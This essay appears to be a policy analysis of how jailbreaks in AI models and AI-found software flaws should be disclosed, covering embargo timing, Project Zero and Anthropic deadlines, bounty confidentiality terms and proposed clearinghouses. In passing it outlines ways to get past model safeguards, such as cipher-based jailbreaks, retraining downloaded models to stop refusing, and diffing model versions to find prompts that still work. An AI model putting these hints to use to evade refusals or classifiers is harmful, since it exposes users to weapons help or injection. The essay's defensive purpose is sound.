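The answer changes if other attackers have probably found the technique already. Suppose each day of secrecy causes 8 units of harm instead of 1. Waiting until day 30 then causes 328 units of harm, and publishing on day 10 is better if C finishes before day 26. So the choice depends on how likely someone else is to have the jailbreak, and on whether publicity speeds up the slowest developer. A deadline that everyone knows about from day 0 is attractive because it puts pressure on C without exposing C's users before it expires.

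The timing of the warning to B and C matters even more. If the researcher tells only A, and A warns the others when it releases its fix, they lose one day. If A says nothing until it publishes on day 30, B finishes its fix on day 40 and C on day 60, and attackers can read about the technique in the meantime.

### Models that nobody can update centrally

Another developer, D, has released its model's weights for anyone to download. D can release a safer version, but it can't replace the copies people already have. Some of those copies will never be fixed, so a rule of waiting until every copy is fixed would mean never disclosing the vulnerability.

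Someone who wants forbidden answers from a downloaded model can run it without a classifier or retrain it to stop refusing, so a new jailbreak gives that person little. Those who run D's model for others, such as a company whose email assistant is built on it, do need a warning. They can put their own classifier in front of the model or switch off a tool. Prompt injection is the bigger danger for them, because the victims are their own users.

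Models released for download are capable enough for their flaws to matter. One example is GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. UK AISI judged it to be only four to seven months behind the best models, according to Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. An embargo on a shared flaw should therefore give the companies that host such models time to act, and then end on a fixed date even though some copies will still be vulnerable.

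### The deadlines that finders set

Researchers who find flaws in other people's software usually choose the publication date, and by convention they give the developer 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, did much to establish this convention. In an early defence of the deadline, Google (2015) reported that, of the 154 bugs developers had fixed by February 2015, 85% were fixed within 90 days. Among the 73 of these that the team had reported since October 2014, the share was 95%. Both figures leave out bugs that were still unfixed, which favours quick repairs, so they are weaker evidence for the deadline than they seem.

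From 2021, Google Project Zero gave developers 90 days to release a patch, then gave users 30 days to install it before publishing the details. Its *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw patched on day 47, whose details come out on day 77.

In July 2025 the team began publicly announcing each vulnerability report within about a week of making it. The notice lists the developer, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. Willis (2025) explained that a company often fixes its own code long before the companies that build on that code pass the fix to users, and with an early notice, those companies know to expect one. The notice contains no technical details, and Willis said it was not a blueprint for attackers.

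A similar notice for jailbreaks would create a public record of how long each developer takes, which outsiders lack today. It would also carry more risk, because someone who hears that a certain chatbot has an open jailbreak can start trying public techniques right away, whereas knowing that a chip driver has a flaw doesn't help most people find it. Willis accepts that the notices may bring unwelcome attention to developers who have nobody downstream to warn, such as a company that hosts its own model and shares the flaw with no one.

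Project Zero changed its rules again on 13 November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team would publish 90 days after a report whether or not a fix existed, and would cut this to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team also dropped the extra 30 days for users to install a patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new limits for flaws that its models find in other people's software, which apply to reports from 1 January 2027. The limit is 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension if the developer is making progress. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is 7 days. By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets no fixed deadline by default for flaws that OpenAI finds in others' software.

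The table applies these rules to a serious flaw with a fix on day 1, 10 or 30.

| Rule | Fix on day 1 | Fix on day 10 | Fix on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, from 2021 | Day 31 | Day 40 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027: first details | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 30 |
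| Anthropic, from January 2027: full technical details | Day 31 | Day 40 | Day 60 |

Under Project Zero's new rule, a fast fix does not change the disclosure date unless the developer asks for earlier publication. This works well for a flaw that several companies share, because a fast fix by A can't expose C. Under Anthropic's default rule, A's fix would trigger publication of the first details on day 1, 29 days before C was ready. Anthropic makes an exception for flaws that affect many projects, and aims to warn every maintainer and help them respond before it publishes. An AI developer that adopts Anthropic's default rule should also adopt this exception.

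Software companies told Project Zero that suddenly cutting the time limit could hurt users while the companies were still learning to work faster. They also worried that engineers would fix the bugs with the tightest deadlines before more dangerous ones, and that a company that couldn't meet a deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich says the team is shortening the limit in stages because of these concerns.

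Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the disclosure deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw than a serious one. Silvanovich is right about the chance of discovery, but Anthropic has good reason to give developers less time to fix serious flaws, because the harm also depends on what an attacker can do with the flaw.

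Under the new policy, Project Zero's deadline also no longer depends on whether the bug has been fixed. Project Zero used to spend a lot of time arguing with developers about whether a bug was really fixed, and it expects more of these arguments as companies respond by disabling code instead of patching it. A set date would suit AI safety fixes particularly well, because people would have the same argument about a retrained classifier that stops most variants of a jailbreak.

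### How fast a patch becomes an attack

Project Zero gave users 30 days to install a patch because attackers used to need skill and time to work out the flaw from it. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, "though imperfect", to assume that attackers need no time, and warns that a waiting period gives people a false sense that the flaw is still secret.

Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) likewise says that every patch also shows attackers how to exploit the flaw it fixes. It describes a website that uses publicly available models to write attacks automatically from the public record of a vulnerability. Aspen Digital cites the Zero Day Clock, a dashboard that puts the average time from disclosure to the first real attack at less than a day. Defenders are much slower, and now take a median of 43 days, up from 32, to fully resolve a vulnerability on the US government's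 list of those that attackers are known to use.

Project Zero's team is very experienced, but Silvanovich gives no measurements to support its assumption. The dashboard's average can include only vulnerabilities that somebody exploited, and it starts from disclosure, which isn't always the day of the patch. So the evidence shows that attackers can turn a patch into an attack quickly when they want to, but not that they do this with most patches within hours. A developer whose system has a dangerous flaw should plan for a quick attack.

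For a developer like D, releasing a fix effectively discloses the flaw, because anyone can compare the old and new versions to find prompts that only the old one answers. D should finish testing in private and warn the largest hosts shortly before release, as OpenStack does with its distributors. It should then publish the fix together with instructions for defenders, because withholding the explanation would mostly deprive the people who need it.

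A company that hosts its model can release a fix as soon as the fix passes its tests and disclose the vulnerability later, because attackers can see only which requests the new classifier refuses. Nobody has published a measurement of how long it takes to work out a jailbreak from a change in refusals. It probably takes longer than finding a software flaw by comparing the program before and after a fix, but Boundary Point Jailbreaking needs only the model's replies, so automated tools may speed it up. In the three-developer example, A can't reasonably hold back its fix for 29 days to protect C, but it should warn B and C no later than the hour the fix goes live.

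### The dispute over confidentiality agreements

A researcher who joins a bounty programme may have no right to warn anyone about the jailbreaks they find. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay selected researchers to look for jailbreaks that give help with biological or chemical weapons, and both require a confidentiality agreement. Under the terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, Anthropic forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme "without express consent", even one it has already fixed, and OpenAI requires participants to keep all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential.

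Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is much more open. Anyone can report without signing an agreement. They may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, so a researcher can't get both a reward and the freedom to publish from Anthropic.

The safety argument for secrecy is strong when a jailbreak involves biological or chemical weapons. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the fix, someone could use it to get help with a weapon. Some danger remains even after the fix, because the prompt may still work on another company's model or, with small changes, on the same one. A model's answer about making a nerve agent also stays just as dangerous after the jailbreak stops working, since nobody can take it back.

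Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that agreements should cover harmful answers and full prompts. They object that the present terms never end and cover much more. It isn't clear under these terms that a researcher may tell a second developer about a jailbreak that works on its model too, so the most widely useful jailbreaks may be the hardest to warn people about. The public and lawmakers can't find out how many serious jailbreaks there are or how fast companies respond. Some researchers refuse to sign and post their findings on X instead, which is the outcome the agreements are supposed to prevent. (Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers. He knows the process from the inside, though he also has an interest in how it changes.)

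They would let researchers describe their work "at a high level" after a fix or an agreed period, and would always let them inform governments and other affected developers. The companies could fairly reply that even a general description is risky. If a model can write an attack from a patch, it may be able to rebuild a jailbreak from a paragraph saying that it used a cipher and a false claim of expert review. This is a good reason to keep some methods secret for a long time, but not to hide the existence of a serious jailbreak, the date the company learned of it or the date it released a fix, because none of that helps an attacker.

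The critics also have the better case on warning other developers. Anthropic gives an outside software company 30 days before it publishes a serious flaw, but it can keep a fixed jailbreak in its own model secret indefinitely. Different rules for public disclosure make sense because the two aren't equally dangerous to publish. But the danger of a weapons jailbreak is why another company with the same weakness should know about it.

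Anthropic has already relaxed one set of confidentiality terms for this reason. Its Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. Partners at first had to keep their findings confidential, but according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, they may now share them with other security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, under the usual norms of responsible disclosure. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* quotes a spokeswoman as saying that partners had originally asked for the confidentiality, and that Anthropic changed the terms so that key information could spread more widely.

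### Who should pass on the warning

For several years, AI developers have discussed warning one another. An early statement, Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, called for a process through which developers would tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them, and said the company was testing one with other labs. The Frontier Model Forum has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its member firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it routinely and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how often members use the agreement to warn one another. The agreement also doesn't help developers that aren't members.

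Sharing the fix can help as much as sharing the warning. If A gave C the machine-written imitations it had used to retrain its classifier, and C then finished on day 12 instead of day 30, total exposure would fall from 41 days to 23. C would still have to run its own tests, because its classifier and users differ from A's.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would handle jailbreak reports for the whole industry. It would work roughly like this:

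1. A researcher whose identity the clearinghouse has checked submits a jailbreak, at any time of year.
2. Staff grade it against a public standard, with help from specialists in subjects such as biology.
3. They tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set an embargo with an end date.
4. Developers share training data and other help with the fix.
5. After the embargo, the researcher can publish and receives a reward from a fund that the developers pay into. The clearinghouse publishes how many jailbreaks it received, how serious they were and how long each model's developer took.

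In the three-developer example, B and C would no longer depend on A's goodwill. But the clearinghouse would hold many working jailbreaks, which would make it a target for thieves. More people would also know each secret, a risk OpenStack limits by keeping its security team small. The clearinghouse could reduce both risks by telling each developer only about jailbreaks that work on its own models, and by deleting dangerous answers once a specialist has graded them.

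CERT/CC already does this job for ordinary software. It takes reports, finds the affected companies, arranges an embargo and publishes an advisory, and no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely. It could take on more jailbreak reports without the need for a new institution, and FLARE-AI can already route reports to it. But it can't make a developer respond, and it would need specialists to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous.

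The US government is building something similar for software flaws. In July 2026 it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that reportedly runs on VINCE, the coordination system developed at Carnegie Mellon. Aspen Digital welcomed the plan but noted that the government had published few details of how it would check or prioritize fixes.

Companies also worry about the legal risks of sharing information. A 2015 US law protects companies that exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, but *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, reported in September that those protections would lapse on 11 December unless Congress renewed them. The law may not cover jailbreaks anyway, so a sharing agreement between AI developers should specify who is liable for what.

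### When reports arrive faster than fixes

A warning helps only if someone has time to act on it. Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in open-source software and publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026) relayed the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
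|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Over those five months Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

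Some of these reports may be wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside check. Security firms it hired had separately confirmed 6,009 flaws by November but had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers, leaving more than 4,000 still unreported. Comparing the 6,009 with the 629 patches would therefore be unfair to maintainers.

The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but according to *Policy Pulse*, the lead developer of curl accepted only one of five. Five is a tiny sample, and the firms count some bugs that a maintainer would not, such as those already reported or those the project doesn't consider worth fixing. But a maintainer has to read every report to find out which kind it is. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using AI to search for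 flaws, and noted that maintainers were starting to use AI to write the fixes.

Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In its policy, Anthropic now promises to agree a pace with a project before sending large numbers of findings, and to include a suggested patch where it can. Shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, warned that maintainers are "just going to burn out and give up". Anthropic seems to see the problem, since Infosecurity Magazine reports that it gave maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had already passed the old 90-day limit.

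Unlike most volunteer projects, AI developers can hire people, but they could also receive too many reports at once, because simple public techniques can produce many universal jailbreaks. If a clearinghouse sent a developer 200 of them on the same day, each with a 30-day limit, staff would have to reproduce them, sort them by technique and test whether one retrained classifier stopped each group. Finders should agree with developers on a pace for sending such batches, as Anthropic does with maintainers, and start with the jailbreaks that are easiest to rediscover.
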